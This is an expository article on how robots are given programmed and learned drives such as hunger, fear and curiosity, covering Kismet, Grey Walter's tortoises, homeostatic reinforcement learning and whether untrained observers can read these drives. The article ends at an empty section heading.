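# Readable drives in robots: programmed and learned wants, fears and curiosity, and how they compare with instinct

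## What it means for a robot to have a drive that people can read

Engineers can give a robot internal states that serve some of the functions of hunger, fear or curiosity in an animal. Such a state is often a number in the robot's memory. It rises and falls with time and with what happens to the robot, and it influences what the robot does next. Roboticists call this state a drive, a term also used in psychology and ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. Some build drives to keep a machine supplied with power or to make it explore. Others build them so that people who know nothing about robots can see what the machine needs and help it.

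The robot head described by Breazeal (1998) in *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using "emotions", "drives" and facial expressions* is designed to turn away when it receives more stimulation than it can take in, a condition she labels "confused". A person watching the robot could easily misread this movement. Suppose a visitor to the laboratory holds a bright toy in front of the robot's face, and the robot follows it with its eyes for half a minute before turning its head away. She could reasonably think the robot is bored and looking for something newer, frightened of the toy, or tired and shutting everything out, when it could well be confused. If she guessed that it was bored, she would probably wave the toy harder and make things worse by adding to the stimulation.

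### The vocabulary

A drive is an internal variable that, when it leaves its preferred range, pushes the agent towards behaviour that restores it. Hunger is the standard animal case. A small home robot might have three drives, for charge, company and novelty, with a preferred, or homeostatic, range for charge of 40 to 100 per cent of a full battery. At 70 per cent the drive has no effect. At 35 per cent the robot starts to favour anything that leads to its charging dock, and at 15 per cent it drops nearly everything else. Some variables can leave their range at either end, as when the robot has too little company during a long afternoon alone or too much in a room full of shouting children.

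Ethologists distinguish consummatory behaviour, which satisfies a drive, from appetitive behaviour, which brings the agent to where it can satisfy the drive. When a fox is hungry, searching a field is appetitive and eating is consummatory. When the robot needs charge, going from room to room looking for its dock is appetitive and sitting on the dock is consummatory. Drives are hard to read partly because an observer mostly sees the appetitive behaviour, and searching looks much the same whatever the search is for.

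Motivation is a broader term, and psychologists disagree on its definition. Broadly, it covers any internal state that helps explain why an animal or a robot starts, continues or abandons a behaviour. Breazeal gives the example of a dog that responds differently to a bone when it is hungry than when it is fleeing danger. The bone is the same, so the difference must come from inside the dog. Likewise, the home robot might chase a ball at 90 per cent charge but roll past it at 20 per cent.

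To describe robots that learn, we need two more terms, which people easily confuse. A reward function is the rule that scores each moment for a learning agent, and the designer usually fixes it. The home robot might earn one point for every minute that a person spends within two metres of it. The closest animal equivalent is that sugar tastes good to an infant before it has learned anything about food, though nobody wrote that rule down. A learned value is the agent's own estimate, from experience, of the reward that will follow from a situation or an action. A dog that jumps up at the sound of its lead has learned such a value. If the sound of keys in the door has on average brought the robot twenty minutes of company, the value of that sound settles near twenty points (ignoring the discount that most learning methods apply to later rewards). If the family starts coming home late and going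 straight to bed, the value drops towards zero, but the reward function stays the same. The robot's learned motivational structure consists of all the values, expectations and preferences it has acquired through its own experience.

Intrinsic motivation has a narrower technical meaning in robotics than in everyday use. In psychology it means doing something for the satisfaction of doing it, as when a child plays with a puppy. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues, 2020) uses a criterion from the roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, under which an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends on comparing information from different stimuli, whatever the stimuli mean. A measure that presupposes what a sensor is about, such as energy or temperature, does not count. The home robot's drive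 for charge is therefore internal to the robot but not an intrinsic motivation, because it depends on one particular signal being the battery level. The drive for company doesn't qualify either, because it depends on identifying which signals come from people. A drive for novelty qualifies if the robot computes novelty from how far its sensor readings depart from its predictions.

An instinct is a disposition that is typical of a species and develops without specific teaching, such as web-building in spiders, though how far the notion holds up is disputed. Robots have no species, so the closest match is a behaviour that every unit of a model has when it leaves the factory, such as backing away from the edge of a table.

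Roboticists first worked out legibility for movement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, call a motion legible if it lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. They distinguish this from predictability, which means matching what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. If a robot hand reaches for a green object with a red one close by, the straight path is the predictable one, but for much of the way it could end at either object. A path that swings out, away from the red object, looks odd but reveals the goal early. People similarly write more carefully for a stranger than in their own diary.

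An observer can know a robot's goal without knowing the drive behind it. If the home robot rolls to the window, its goal is obvious, but it may be seeking company (someone is in the garden) or novelty (a lorry is unloading). A drive is legible when an observer can correctly tell from the outside that it is at work. The most important observer here is the untrained one, who has never studied robotics and does not know how this robot works inside. A designer can help such a person by adding a display, which is a face, posture, sound or light pattern intended to show an internal state. A cat's arched back and a red glow on the robot's shell would both be displays.

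### Three questions that need separate answers

A toy that yawns on a ten-minute timer has no internal state that corresponds to being tired, even though it may look sleepy. An experimenter can test whether an internal state governs a robot's behaviour by changing the number that represents that state, keeping the robot's surroundings the same, and seeing whether the robot acts differently. A drive that passes this test is real in a modest, mechanical sense, but the test doesn't show whether the robot feels anything.

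Whether an untrained observer can identify the state is a separate question, and it is easier to study in robots than in animals. An experimenter can log the robot's variables and compare them with what the observer said at that moment, but no comparable log exists for a dog. The baseline for the observer's accuracy is chance, which is one third when a person picks blindly among three drives that come up equally often.

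Breazeal writes that humans easily recognise her robot's facial expressions, but her paper reports no test of recognition. In the early experiments it does report, the person playing with the robot supplied its input by moving sliders on a screen. Those experiments are evidence that changes in the robot's drives changed its face, but they don't show how a stranger would have interpreted it.

A robot could pass every test of control and recognition and still leave open whether its drive belongs to it in any sense that matters, or is only the designer's wish carried out by the robot. Scheunemann and colleagues, who build intrinsically motivated robots, concede that these motivations are strictly speaking extrinsic, because people put them there. Whether that makes the drives any less the robot's depends on what it takes for a drive to be one's own, which is a philosophical question more than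 an experimental one.

### Liking a robot, finding it lifelike, and knowing what it wants

Much of the research on how people see robots measures their general impressions of a robot rather than whether they can read its drives. In *Measurement Instruments for the Anthropomorphism, Animacy, Likeability, Perceived Intelligence, and Perceived Safety*, Bartneck, Kulić and colleagues (2008) put together a set of questionnaires, the Godspeed series, so that laboratories could compare their results. People rate a robot on scales between two opposite words. The pairs for animacy, or lifelikeness, include dead and alive, stagnant and lively, and inert and interactive, while those for likeability include unfriendly and friendly. No item covers what the robot is trying to do or what it needs. A guess about a drive can be correct or incorrect, but a rating of friendliness has no right answer. Bartneck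 and colleagues advise using the scores to compare robots, not as absolute values.

The same caution applies to warmth, a social-psychological measure of how friendly and trustworthy someone seems. Scheunemann and colleagues had 24 people interact with a small rolling robot under two control programs, one of them intrinsically motivated, and participants rated the robot as warmer under that program. In *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior* (2020), perceived warmth and competence were the strongest predictors of whether participants wanted to interact with a robot again. These findings are useful for keeping people engaged, but they don't show whether any participant could have said what was motivating the robot.

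People can be fond of a robot, or find it lifelike, without being able to tell what it wants. Banino (2026) notes in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* that owners of robot vacuum cleaners have named them, decorated them and mourned them when they broke down, and this affection does not depend on reading any drive. Bartneck and colleagues describe robots that behave more or less at random while users see patterns in the behaviour and take them for intelligence. Such a robot might briefly score well on lifelikeness, but every account of what it wants would be wrong. Nearly everyone can tell from a red battery symbol that a phone needs charging, yet nobody thinks the phone is alive. A robot's drives are legible only if people can say correctly what it wants, and high scores for affection or lifelikeness are weak evidence of that at best.

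### From tortoises to companions

The first robots with something like hunger date from the late 1940s. William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two wheeled "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, and was showing them to the press by December 1949. *The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) reconstructs their workings from Walter's notes and circuit diagrams. Two vacuum tubes amplified the signal from a light sensor. A moderate light made the tortoise stop scanning and head towards it, while a very bright one tripped a second relay and made it veer away. As the batteries ran down, the amplifiers weakened, and a lamp bright enough to repel a freshly charged tortoise no longer did so. Walter put such a lamp in a hutch with a battery charger. A tortoise with low batteries should therefore have gone in, recharged, and left once the lamp repelled it again.

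This is about as simple as a drive can be, since no component represented hunger and the fading battery alone produced the behavior. It is less clear how well it worked. Holland found no record that the full cycle ever ran with complete success, and Walter admitted that most of his creatures, left to themselves, would run out of power on the way. The lamp eventually set fire to the hutch, and the replacement hutch never had a charger.

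The tortoises were also hard to read. Walter photographed them in the dark with candles on their backs to record their paths as trails of light. One trail shows Elsie approaching a lamp and circling it at a distance. According to an old caption, she was avoiding the excessive brightness. Holland, working from the circuit diagram, concludes that light-seeking and ordinary scanning could have produced the same path without any avoidance. A live robot would give an observer more to go on than a still photograph, but even an expert who knew every behaviour the machine was capable of could not tell from its path which ones had produced it.

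Robot designers began to draw seriously on ethology in the 1990s. Breazeal took her account of drives from the ethologists Nikolaas Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz, and based her software partly on Bruce Blumberg's 1996 thesis on animated creatures. The roboticist Ronald Arkin describes a line of robots that starts from the sowbug and the praying mantis and includes drives such as hunger and fear. Breazeal's robot head, which became famous as Kismet, combined drives with a face so that a person could look after it as a caretaker looks after an infant.

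Next came curious robots, whose interests shifted as they learned. *The Playground Experiment*, by Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues at Sony's laboratory in Paris, describes a robot motivated to seek out the situations in which its predictions were improving fastest. It therefore avoided both what it could already predict and what it could not learn to predict. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives a fuller account of the system. By then there were enough rival schemes for Oudeyer and Kaplan to draw up a typology of them in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (2007).

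Companies now sell similar robots as companions. Casio's Moflin, a furry palm-sized robot that reached Japan in 2024 and the United States in October 2025, may express loneliness or sadness if its owner neglects it, according to BGR's *4 Robot Companions That High-Tech Pet Lovers Need To See*. A phone app shows its emotional state, so an owner could guess first and then check, though only against the maker's own labels. The Familiar is a larger furry robot that Colin Angle, the former head of the vacuum-cleaner company iRobot, unveiled as a prototype in May 2026, with sales expected in 2027. In Banino's account, its makers talk mostly about how it will learn to recognise its owner's routines and moods, and hardly at all about how the owner would tell what the Familiar itself wants.

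## How a programmed drive gains control of behaviour

An animal gets hungrier whether or not food is nearby, and Breazeal gave Kismet's drives the same property. Each drive is a number that grows steadily over time until the robot does something that satisfies it. This number affects behaviour only because the software lets it compete for control of the robot's motors.

### The loop, step by step

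A high positive value for one of Kismet's drives means that the robot is getting too little stimulation, and a large negative value means that it is getting too much. In *Infant-like Social Interactions between a Robot and a Human Caretaker*, Breazeal and Scassellati describe the next version of the robot, whose drives range from −2000 to 2000. The robot counts as bored once its drive for stimulation rises above 400, which happens with time if nobody is around.

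The same rule then governs almost everything else. Every drive, behaviour, emotion and percept (such as "there is a face") is a small process with an activation level x:

x = (w₁i₁ + w₂i₂ + … + wₙiₙ) + b

The inputs i come from other processes or from the senses. Each weight w sets how much an input counts, and a negative weight makes the input inhibit the process. The bias b is a constant that makes the process easier or harder to activate. When x exceeds a threshold, the process becomes active, and if the process is a behaviour, the robot starts doing it. An active process also passes some of its activation to the processes connected to it.

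Kismet satisfies its social drive by playing with people, which is the drive's consummatory behaviour. This behaviour receives input from the drive and from face detection. The further the drive moves out of its range, the more it activates the behaviour. While the robot plays, the behaviour sends a signal back through a negative weight, which lowers the drive. The drive then adds less and less activation, until the behaviour falls below its threshold and stops.

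Sometimes the surroundings make the consummatory behaviour impossible. Kismet can't play with people in an empty room, however high its social drive climbs. In Breazeal's design, the drive can then activate an appetitive behaviour, and one drive may have several. *Old Tricks, New Dogs* (Blumberg, 1997), a thesis that Breazeal drew on, gives the example of a hungry creature with one behaviour for eating and three for getting fed: rattling its dish, barking and knocking over the rubbish.

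The list of parts tested in the early experiments on Kismet includes no appetitive behaviour. But a robot that depends on people can get a need met by showing it, and Kismet's face served some of the same purpose, since a person who saw it looking sad might come over and play.

### Kismet's four drives

The 1998 design has four drives. The labels in the table are Breazeal's own.

| Drive | Where it drifts if nothing satisfies it | Opposite extreme | Consummatory behaviour |
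|---|---|---|---|
| Social | lonely | asocial | playing with people |
| Stimulation | bored | confused | playing with toys |
| Security | secure | insecure | having its expectations violated |
| Fatigue | exhausted | none named | sleep |

For the security drive, Breazeal intended the robot to learn to predict the effects of its own actions. If its predictions kept coming true, the drive would drift towards "secure", which sounds like a good state but which she treats as a kind of boredom. A surprise would push the drive back. This drive makes little sense in a robot that has not yet learned any predictions, and the version that Breazeal and Scassellati tested has only the other three drives.

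The overwhelmed regime works differently from ordinary need. If someone shakes a toy violently in front of the robot, its drive for stimulation passes through the homeostatic range to the negative end. The drive then stops supporting play and supports any behaviour that would reduce the stimulation, such as closing the eyes. However, the toy is a strong enough input to keep the robot playing without the drive's support.

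Breazeal and Scassellati recorded a run in which the robot began bored and a person gave it small, gentle waves of the hand. Within about 25 seconds the drive was back in range, and it stayed there until the person switched to large, sweeping movements at 45 seconds. By 75 seconds the drive was close to the overwhelmed extreme and the robot looked terrified. The person paused, then went back to gentle waving, and the drive recovered. When the waving stopped for good, at 105 seconds, the robot drifted back into boredom, which left the drive as far out of balance as the sweeping movements had.

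Breazeal designed sleep to lower the robot's fatigue and also return every other drive to its homeostatic range, even drives that nothing has satisfied. If any drive reaches its extreme and nobody has helped, the robot goes to sleep as a last resort. She compares this to infants in extreme distress, who may fall into a disturbed sleep. In one of the later runs, an experimenter kept swinging a stuffed cow at the robot after it had shown disgust and then anger. At about 30 seconds, the social drive hit its limit and the robot went to sleep, which shut out the cow. The robot woke with its drives in balance.

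Breazeal programmed these drives rather than having the robot learn them. She left all the learning parts of the system out of the 1998 tests, which used on-screen sliders. Breazeal and Scassellati replaced the sliders with cameras but still left learning for future work. Discover magazine also reported that Kismet wasn't "really learning yet". Experience could change a drive's current value, so the robot would be more ready to play after a quiet spell, but it could not change the weights, the thresholds or what satisfied the drive.

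### The older models behind the loop

Konrad Lorenz pictured each kind of behaviour as having its own supply of energy, which builds up like liquid in a reservoir behind a valve. A suitable stimulus opens the valve, and performing the behaviour drains the reservoir. The model predicts that the longer an animal has gone without performing a behaviour, the weaker the stimulus it needs. Under enough pressure, the behaviour should occur with no stimulus, so a bird long deprived of insects might snap at empty air. Performing the behaviour should also bring relief even if it achieves nothing. Blumberg notes that few researchers now accept the model in detail, though they agree that internal factors matter.

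As in Lorenz's model, Kismet's drives build up with time, and running the consummatory behaviour lowers them without any check that the need was met. Kismet differs from the model on overflow, because three of its four consummatory behaviours can't start without an outside stimulus. For example, it never plays when no one is there. The exception is sleep, which fatigue alone can start.

Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen also proposed that animals recognise important things by a few simple features, which are picked out by a filter they called a releasing mechanism. Blumberg's example is the herring gull chick, which responds to a red dot moving up and down. The parent's beak has such a dot, but a stick with a red dot on the end works too. Kismet made the same sort of mistake with the stuffed cow. Its face detector accepted the cow's face, so moving the cow gently satisfied the social drive. When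 the experimenter turned the cow's back to the robot, it became lonely again. An observer who said that the robot wanted company would have been right about what the designers intended, but the drive's level changed in response to a face-like pattern moving at a moderate speed.

Tinbergen arranged behaviour in a hierarchy. A broad tendency such as reproduction is at the top, activities such as fighting and nest-building are below it, and single acts such as biting are below those. Internal factors act mainly near the top, while particular stimuli select among the activities lower down. If this is right, related behaviours should become available together. A male stickleback in breeding condition should be ready to fight, build and court, depending on what it meets, and a rival that provokes an attack in spring should provoke little response in winter. An animal should also keep searching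 in a general way until it meets the stimulus for a more specific activity. Kismet's later software has a hierarchy of this kind, with separate branches for people, toys and rest.

Clark Hull, an American psychologist, approached the problem through experiments on learning. In the simplest form of his theory, the strength of a response is drive multiplied by habit, where habit is what the animal has built up through rewarded practice. If either is zero, there is no response. A well-trained rat that has just eaten should not run a maze for food, and a starving rat that has never seen the maze has no habit of running it. Hunger should also make more difference to a practised animal. With illustrative numbers, if drive doubles from 10 to 20, the response rises from 2 to 4 when habit is 0.2, and from 8 to 16 when habit is 0.8.

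Kismet adds the inputs to a behaviour, whereas Hull's rule multiplies them. A robot with no shortage of stimulation would therefore ignore a toy under Hull's rule, but in Breazeal's robot a lively enough toy can start play even when there is no need, which is how the robot gets overwhelmed. Blumberg says that a behaviour may combine its inputs by adding, multiplying or a mixture of the two.

### When company overtakes charge

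A robot with several drives needs a way to choose between them. *Sociable Machines* (Breazeal, 2000) reports that Kismet organises its behaviour around one drive at a time. The choice of drive also affects how the robot treats what it sees. *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (Breazeal, 2003) explains that a toy is desired while the robot is tending to its drive for stimulation, but undesired while it is tending to its social drive, even if someone is still moving the toy in the same way.

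To choose, the robot has to put needs and opportunities on a common scale. Blumberg gives the example of a person who is hungry enough at four in the morning to eat a slice of dubious old pizza, and who on another occasion eats chocolate cake after a full meal because the cake is good enough to make up for the lack of hunger. A bystander who took eating as a sign of hunger would be wrong about the cake.

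The home robot with drives for charge, company and novelty can show how the sums work out. All the numbers here are invented. Charge keeps its range of 40 to 100, and company should stay between 50 and 80. Novelty stays in range throughout, so the table omits it. The robot computes two activations:

- Charge: 2 × (points below 40) + 2
- Company: 1 × (points below 50) + 25 if a person is in view

This is Kismet's weighted sum with specific weights. Charge has the larger weight and a small positive bias because the robot can't do anything else with a flat battery. The robot acts on the drive with the higher activation if that activation is above 10, and otherwise idles. If it can't satisfy the drive at once, it searches for something that would. Each step lasts five minutes and uses 3 points of charge. Company falls by 4 points in a step without contact and rises by 5 in a step spent with someone.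 The robot's owner has moved the dock, so finding it takes time.

| Step | Charge | Company | Person in view | Charge activation | Company activation | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 58 | no | 2 | 0 | idles |
| 2 | 41 | 54 | no | 2 | 0 | idles |
| 3 | 38 | 50 | no | 6 | 0 | idles |
| 4 | 35 | 46 | no | 12 | 4 | searches for the dock |
| 5 | 32 | 42 | yes | 18 | 33 | goes to the person |
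| 6 | 29 | 47 | yes | 24 | 28 | stays with the person |
| 7 | 26 | 52 | yes | 30 | 25 | searches for the dock |
| 8 | 23 | 48 | no | 36 | 2 | finds the dock and charges |

At step 3 the charge drive has left its range, but its activation is still too low to have any effect. At step 4 the robot starts looking for the dock. Then someone walks in, and at step 5 the company drive overtakes the charge drive, with an activation of 33 against 18.

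The robot changed course because the visitor arrived, not because it had suddenly become much lonelier. At that moment both drives were 8 points below their ranges, and charge counted for twice as much per point. Without the visitor, company would have stood at 8 and the search would have continued. A person who watched the robot abandon its search and roll across the room could easily conclude, mistakenly, that it needed company more than power. Any observer who tries to read a drive from a single choice will face this problem, and it helps to know what the robot would have done without the opportunity.

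By step 7 the company drive is back in range, but the sight of the person still contributes 25 points. The robot leaves only because charge has reached 30. Under Hull's rule, which multiplies need by opportunity, the company drive's activation would have dropped to zero as soon as the need was gone.

### Flitting between two drives

Problems arise when two drives are about equally strong. Suppose the dock is at one end of a long hall, a person is sitting at the other, and the robot takes two minutes to travel between them. Each drive's activation falls by 2 points for every minute the robot spends satisfying that drive and rises by 1 point for every minute it doesn't. Both start at 20, and the robot switches whenever the other drive's activation is higher. These numbers are also invented and are separate from those in the table.

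After the robot charges for a minute, its drive for company has the higher activation, so it sets off down the hall. It soon settles into a pattern of two minutes at each end with two minutes of travel in between, which means it spends half its time travelling. Although it is constantly active, both activations rise by 2 points every eight-minute round. If it stayed ten minutes at each end, a round would take 24 minutes and both activations would fall by 6 points.

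The remedy is to make the robot slower to switch behaviours, most simply by adding a persistence term, a bonus for whatever behaviour is already running. The robot in the table also needs this bonus to stay on the dock long enough. If it gains 10 points of charge a step there, then two steps after docking it has 43 per cent charge and its charge activation has dropped to 2, too low to keep it charging. Fifteen minutes later it will need the dock again. A bonus of 9 would raise the activation to 11, just above the threshold, so the robot would go on charging until another behaviour had a higher activation.

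Another way is to let the behaviours inhibit each other. While one behaviour runs, it reduces its rival's activation by its own activation multiplied by a number called the inhibitory gain. The rival can therefore take over only if its activation is greater than the gain times that of the current behaviour. With a gain of 1, the slightest lead is enough, so the robot switches behaviours often. A higher gain makes each behaviour last longer against its rivals. Blumberg takes the idea of tuning persistence this way from earlier work by Ludlow.

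With a gain of 1.3, the robot in the table still turns to the visitor at step 5, since 33 is more than 1.3 times 18. At step 7, charge would need 32.5 points to regain control but has only 30, so the robot stays for another five minutes and leaves with 23 per cent of its battery instead of 26. With a gain of 2, company would need more than 36 points at step 5, so the robot would ignore the visitor and keep looking for the dock. No single gain suits every household. Raising it helps the robot finish jobs and waste less time on switching, but the robot then takes fewer opportunities and may look oblivious.

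Blumberg also argues that losing behaviours should still be able to influence movements that don't conflict with the winner's. A dog on its way to a food dish can wag its tail and steer around an approaching toddler. If the winning behaviour alone controlled every motor, the behaviour for approaching food would have to include instructions for wagging the tail and avoiding toddlers. Letting losing behaviours influence movement shows an observer more of the robot's internal state, but that state may be harder to read because several drives can show at once.

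### Drives that starve and drives that nothing satisfies

Persistence can go too far, so that one drive shuts out the others. A single badly chosen weight is enough to cause this. If the home robot's charge had a weight of 0.5 instead of 2, its activation could never rise above 22, even with an empty battery. Because a person in view is worth 25, the robot would stay beside a visitor until its battery ran out.

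In Breazeal and Scassellati's robot Kismet, playing inhibits sleep. When nobody disturbed the robot, its fatigue passed the threshold of 1600 after 95 seconds and it went to sleep. Later in the same run, a person kept playing with the tired robot, and it could not fall asleep. Its fatigue went on rising, and it began to look angry and then furious. Emergency sleep ended the game only when the fatigue drive was close to its maximum. The rule that a drive near its limit overrides everything else is crude but effective. In most cases, the person would presumably have seen the robot's expression and stopped playing long before then.

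Boredom is a gentler way to keep a strong drive from staying in control too long. Blumberg, again following Ludlow, gives each behaviour a level of interest that declines while the behaviour runs, so weaker drives eventually get a turn. Some animals seem to divide their time this way, turning to a low-priority activity before they have finished a more pressing one. Interest can also fall faster when a behaviour is making no progress, which would stop a robot from continuing to push at a door that won't open.

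A drive is hardest to manage when nothing in the surroundings can satisfy it. If the home robot's family goes away for a week, its company drive will keep rising and it will keep searching empty rooms. Adjusting persistence or inhibition won't help, because there is nobody to find. A limit on searching helps, and Blumberg suggests setting it by experience. If searches have usually succeeded within ten minutes, it is reasonable for the robot to give up soon after that.

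In the later version of Kismet, failure to reach a goal changes the robot's state. When it is looking for people and sees no face, it is at first prompted to explore. If the absence continues, a separate process registers a long-term loss. Breazeal designed the robot to look sorrowful after a prolonged absence of whatever it is seeking, so that someone will come and attend to it. A measure of frustration also rises when a behaviour makes no progress towards its goal, and gradually moves the robot from withdrawal towards anger. These expressions don't help when nobody is there to see them, and only sleep can then bring the social drive back into range.

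Resetting a drive in this way is harmless when the drive is only a number that the designer has chosen to keep, so a robot loses nothing by waking up no longer lonely. The charge drive, however, is tied to the state of a real battery. If the home robot reset that drive to 70 per cent after failing to find the dock, the robot would stop looking and soon run out of power.

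## How a robot learns what to want, what to fear and what to explore

When its owner moved the charging dock, the home robot had to search the house for it. A robot with only programmed drives would search the same way again the next day. A robot that can also learn may learn to go straight to the dock's new place, wait by the front door when people usually come home, and keep away from the stairs. To do this, it only has to change its estimates of what each situation will lead to, not its drives.

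### Reward, value and prediction error

Reinforcement learning is a set of methods for training an agent through the results of its own actions. At each step, the agent observes its current situation, or state, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. It learns to choose the actions that bring the largest total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor, written γ and set between 0 and 1, determines how much less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 the step after that. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) treats the inside of the agent's body as part of its environment. Similarly, the home robot's state includes its battery level as well as the room it is in.

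The robot can't know the total in advance, so it keeps an estimate V for each state, which is that state's learned value. After every step it corrects the estimate for the state it has just left:

prediction error = reward + γ × V(new state) − V(old state)

new estimate of V(old state) = V(old state) + α × prediction error

The prediction error (in full, the temporal difference error) measures how much better or worse things have just turned out than the robot predicted. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, limits how much one lucky or unlucky event changes the estimate.

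Suppose the robot hears keys in the door, a state it values at 10. The door opens, and the robot receives a reward of 2 and sees a person in the hall, a new state it values at 16. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the prediction error is 2 + 0.9 × 16 − 10 = 6.4, so the value of the sound of keys rises from 10 to 10.64. If the robot had already valued the sound at 16.4, the error would have been zero, and it would have learned nothing from the same reward.

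Many programs store a value for each action in each state, rather than one value for the state. Broekens (2018) points out in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* that learning these values and using them to choose actions are separate processes. A robot will usually take the action with the highest value, but it must sometimes try another, or it will never discover a quicker way to the dock.

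### Wants that grow out of needs

Somebody has to decide what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the needs of the body, so their method suits a robot that already has drives. They start from the distance between the body's current state and its preferred state:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

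Here h₁ is the current level of one variable, such as body temperature, and h₁* is its preferred level. The exponents n and m control how steeply the distance grows. Keramati and Gutkin call D the drive, but "total drive" is clearer here because the home robot has three drives. The reward for an event is the total drive before it minus the total drive after it. Eating is rewarding to a hungry animal because it brings the animal closer to its preferred state.

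If both exponents are 1, the total drive is the sum of the gaps. The home robot has preferred ranges instead of single preferred levels, so we can measure each gap to the nearest edge of the range and count it as zero inside. Suppose charge is at 35, which is 5 points too low, and company is at 42, which is 8 points too low. The total drive is 13. After five minutes with a person, company has risen to 47 and charge has fallen to 32. The gaps are now 3 and 8, so the total is 11 and the reward is 2. If the battery had started at 80 per cent, the reward for the same visit would have been 5, because charge would have stayed within its range. If company had also started at 78, the visit would have taken it to 83, which is 3 points above the top of its range, and the reward would have been −3. The reward function is the same in all three cases, but the reward for the visit depends on the robot's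 starting levels.

Keramati and Gutkin show that larger exponents, with n greater than m and m greater than 1, reproduce several facts about animals. With n = 4 and m = 2, if only company is out of range, reducing its gap from 10 to 5 gives a reward of 75, while reducing it from 20 to 15 gives 175. The same five points of company are therefore more rewarding when the gap is larger. If charge is also 20 points too low, reducing the company gap from 10 to 5 gives only about 11.5. A pressing need makes meeting other needs less rewarding, much as hunger inhibits sexual behaviour in animals. The same exponents also make the agent cautious, because one large deviation is worse than several small ones with the same total.

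The idea that reward is the reduction of a drive goes back to Clark Hull. It had difficulty explaining why people work for things like money, since a banknote reduces no bodily need. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, such things acquire value through learning, as can be illustrated with the home robot's front doorway.

Suppose someone comes home every evening at six and stays with the robot long enough to raise its company level from 30 to 50, which reduces the total drive by 20. To keep the sums short, we treat the visit as a single step and ignore what the robot loses while waiting. The learning rate is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and all values start at zero. Each evening the robot goes from the hall to the doorway and then meets the person.

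| Evening | Value of the hall afterwards | Value of the doorway afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 15 |
| 3 | 9 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 18.8 |

On the first evening, the robot predicts no reward in the doorway and receives 20, so the doorway's value rises by half of that, to 10. The hall's value doesn't change yet, because the doorway was still worth zero when the robot left the hall. On the second evening, moving from the hall to a doorway worth 10 produces a prediction error of 9, and the hall's value rises by half of that, to 4.5. In this way, value spreads backwards from the visit one step at a time.

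The doorway itself provides no company, but after the fourth evening, a robot that reaches it from a corridor it values at zero gets a prediction error of nearly 17 before anyone has appeared. That error is enough to teach the robot to go to the doorway from other parts of the house, and in this sense it wants the doorway for its own sake. If the family starts using the back door, each fruitless wait will only halve the doorway's value, so the robot will keep waiting there for some days.

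A robot that stored only one value for each place would also go to the doorway when it had already had plenty of company. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this by having the agent learn about combinations of internal and external states, so the doorway has a different value when the robot is lonely than when it is satisfied, but this gives the robot more to learn. A rival account, incentive salience theory, needs only one stored value, which the animal multiplies by its current need. Keramati and Gutkin object that animals also act before any need exists. In an experiment they cite, animals received a distinctive cue each day before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the temperature drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm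 themselves in advance. The home robot could similarly learn to charge at five o'clock, with its battery still at 60 per cent, because the company that arrives at six usually keeps it away from the dock.

Discounting is essential. Suppose the total drive rises from 0 to 30 in one step and returns to 0 in the next. The rewards are −30 and +30, so without discounting they cancel, and the robot has no reason to avoid the rise. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the recovery counts as only +27, so the net reward is −3. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, with discounting, the behaviour that maximises this kind of reward also minimises discounted deviations from the preferred state.

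Researchers still use this reward in nearly its original form. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) multiplies the drop in drive by a constant and uses the result to reward agents that have partners. In one condition, an agent observes its partner's internal state as well as its own. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews the theory and presents autonomous robots as a possible future application, so the approach is more mature as an account of animals than as a way to build machines.

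### Fear before the harm

The learning rule that makes the doorway attractive can also make the robot avoid a staircase. Suppose the home robot falls from the top step, for a reward of −100. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the top step drops from 0 to −50. The next time the robot moves from the landing to the top step, the prediction error is −45, and the landing's value drops to −22.5, even if the robot then backs away safely. The landing's lower value now favours turning round before reaching it, although the robot has never been harmed there. This is fear in the functional sense, a learned expectation of loss that produces avoidance before any harm occurs.

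The robot had to fall once to learn this, and some falls would destroy it. Keramati and Gutkin describe one way an agent can learn about extremes without visiting them. They simulated agents that began 30 units from their preferred state and did not know which direction was harmful. An agent could stray far only by taking many steps in the wrong direction in a row, which was unlikely, and whenever it turned back, it had already learned that its outward steps were bad. Of 100,000 agents that took 1,500 steps each, none strayed further than 61 units. This works when danger builds up gradually, as with a draining battery, but it would not help at the top of the stairs, where a single step can cause a disastrous fall.

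Another option is to give the robot a warning. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) built a simulated agent for an environment where fatal states end the run but give no penalty to learn from. In place of a parent's warning, they stored a few short image sequences in the agent's memory as examples of dangerous behaviour. A network compares the agent's latest views with these sequences and discourages the agent when they match. The researchers report that the agent learned to avoid fatal states without having to experience them first. Changing the threshold for the fear response produced a range of behaviours that they liken to anxiety disorders.

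A robot can become too fearful, because avoiding something keeps it from finding out that its fear is mistaken. If someone fits a gate at the top of the stairs, a robot that never goes near the landing won't discover that it is now safe. In *The Irrational Machine* (2025), a simulated agent searches a grid for food, which it can see but can't tell is poisonous or not. The agent develops a stable avoidance, which the paper calls a phobia and attributes to a biased memory of risk.

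### Reading emotions off the learning rule

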